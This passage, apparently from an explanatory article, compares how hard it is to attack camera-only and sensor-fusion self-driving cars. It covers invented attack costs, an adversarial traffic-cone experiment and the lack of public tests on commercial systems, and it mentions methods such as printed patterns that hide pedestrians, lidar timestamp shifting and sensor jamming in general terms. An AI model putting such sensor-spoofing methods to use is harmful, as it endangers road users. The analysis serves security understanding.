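### Does removing sensors solve the conflict?

Musk's question is a good one, because a conflict between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. If Tesla's old radar caused many false alarms, turning it off could have made the cars safer in ordinary traffic. But he gave no figures in his post to support the claim.

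The argument is weaker for attacks. A car with only cameras has no conflict between kinds of sensor, but if a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the cameras, no other sensor can reveal the mistake.

In the earlier example with invented costs, corrupting the camera cost 1, the radar 4 and the lidar 6. On a camera-only car, hiding a real object and creating a false one would each cost 1. Adding lidar and radar raises the cost of one of these attacks to 11 and leaves the other at 1, whichever of the two simple rules the car uses. Adding a camera lowered the cost of one attack in that example only because the comparison began with a lidar-only car.

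This result assumes that the camera is the easiest sensor to corrupt, and it leaves out attacks that are possible only with several kinds of sensor, such as shifting the lidar's timestamps relative to the camera's. It also doesn't cover learned fusion, for which the best available comparison is an experiment with a coloured traffic cone. The cone fooled the camera-only BEVFormer slightly more than the fusion model DeepInteraction and far more than BEVFusion, another fusion model. None of the three is Tesla's or Waymo's software, so the experiment can't show which company's cars are easier to attack.

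The companies' statements don't answer the question either, because they are about accuracy and reliability rather than resistance to attack. Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles are evidence of how its vehicles handle ordinary traffic and weather, but we can't use them to judge resistance to attack unless we know how many people have tried one.

### No public test of a commercial fusion system

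A limited search found no independent test of an attack on a commercial system that fuses camera, lidar and radar, and no confirmed attack on one in ordinary traffic. An independent test would be hard to arrange. Khan and colleagues point out that few academic researchers have access to commercial fusion software, and that road experiments require closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive vehicles. They suggest connecting real vehicle hardware to simulated input as a cheaper step.

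In narrower security research on commercial cars, researchers have jammed sensors on a Tesla and tried published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition of four commercial models. The sign tests showed that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after detecting it, which a test on single images would miss. But neither kind of test shows how a car would combine false camera data with clean lidar and radar data.

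Companies may have run such tests privately. Cao and colleagues had told 31 companies about their altered traffic cone by January 2022, so the industry has known about attacks on fused perception for years.

The lack of confirmed attacks is some evidence that they are rare. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's cars would have taken ten million hours to drive 200 million miles. At the rate supposed in the section on alarms, one attack in 10,000 hours, they would have faced about 1,000 attacks, and there is no public sign of anything like that. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, though. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, without linking any to an attack. If someone had hidden an obstacle from a car's sensors, the crash might have looked like an ordinary detection failure, especially if the attacker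 removed the object before anyone investigated.
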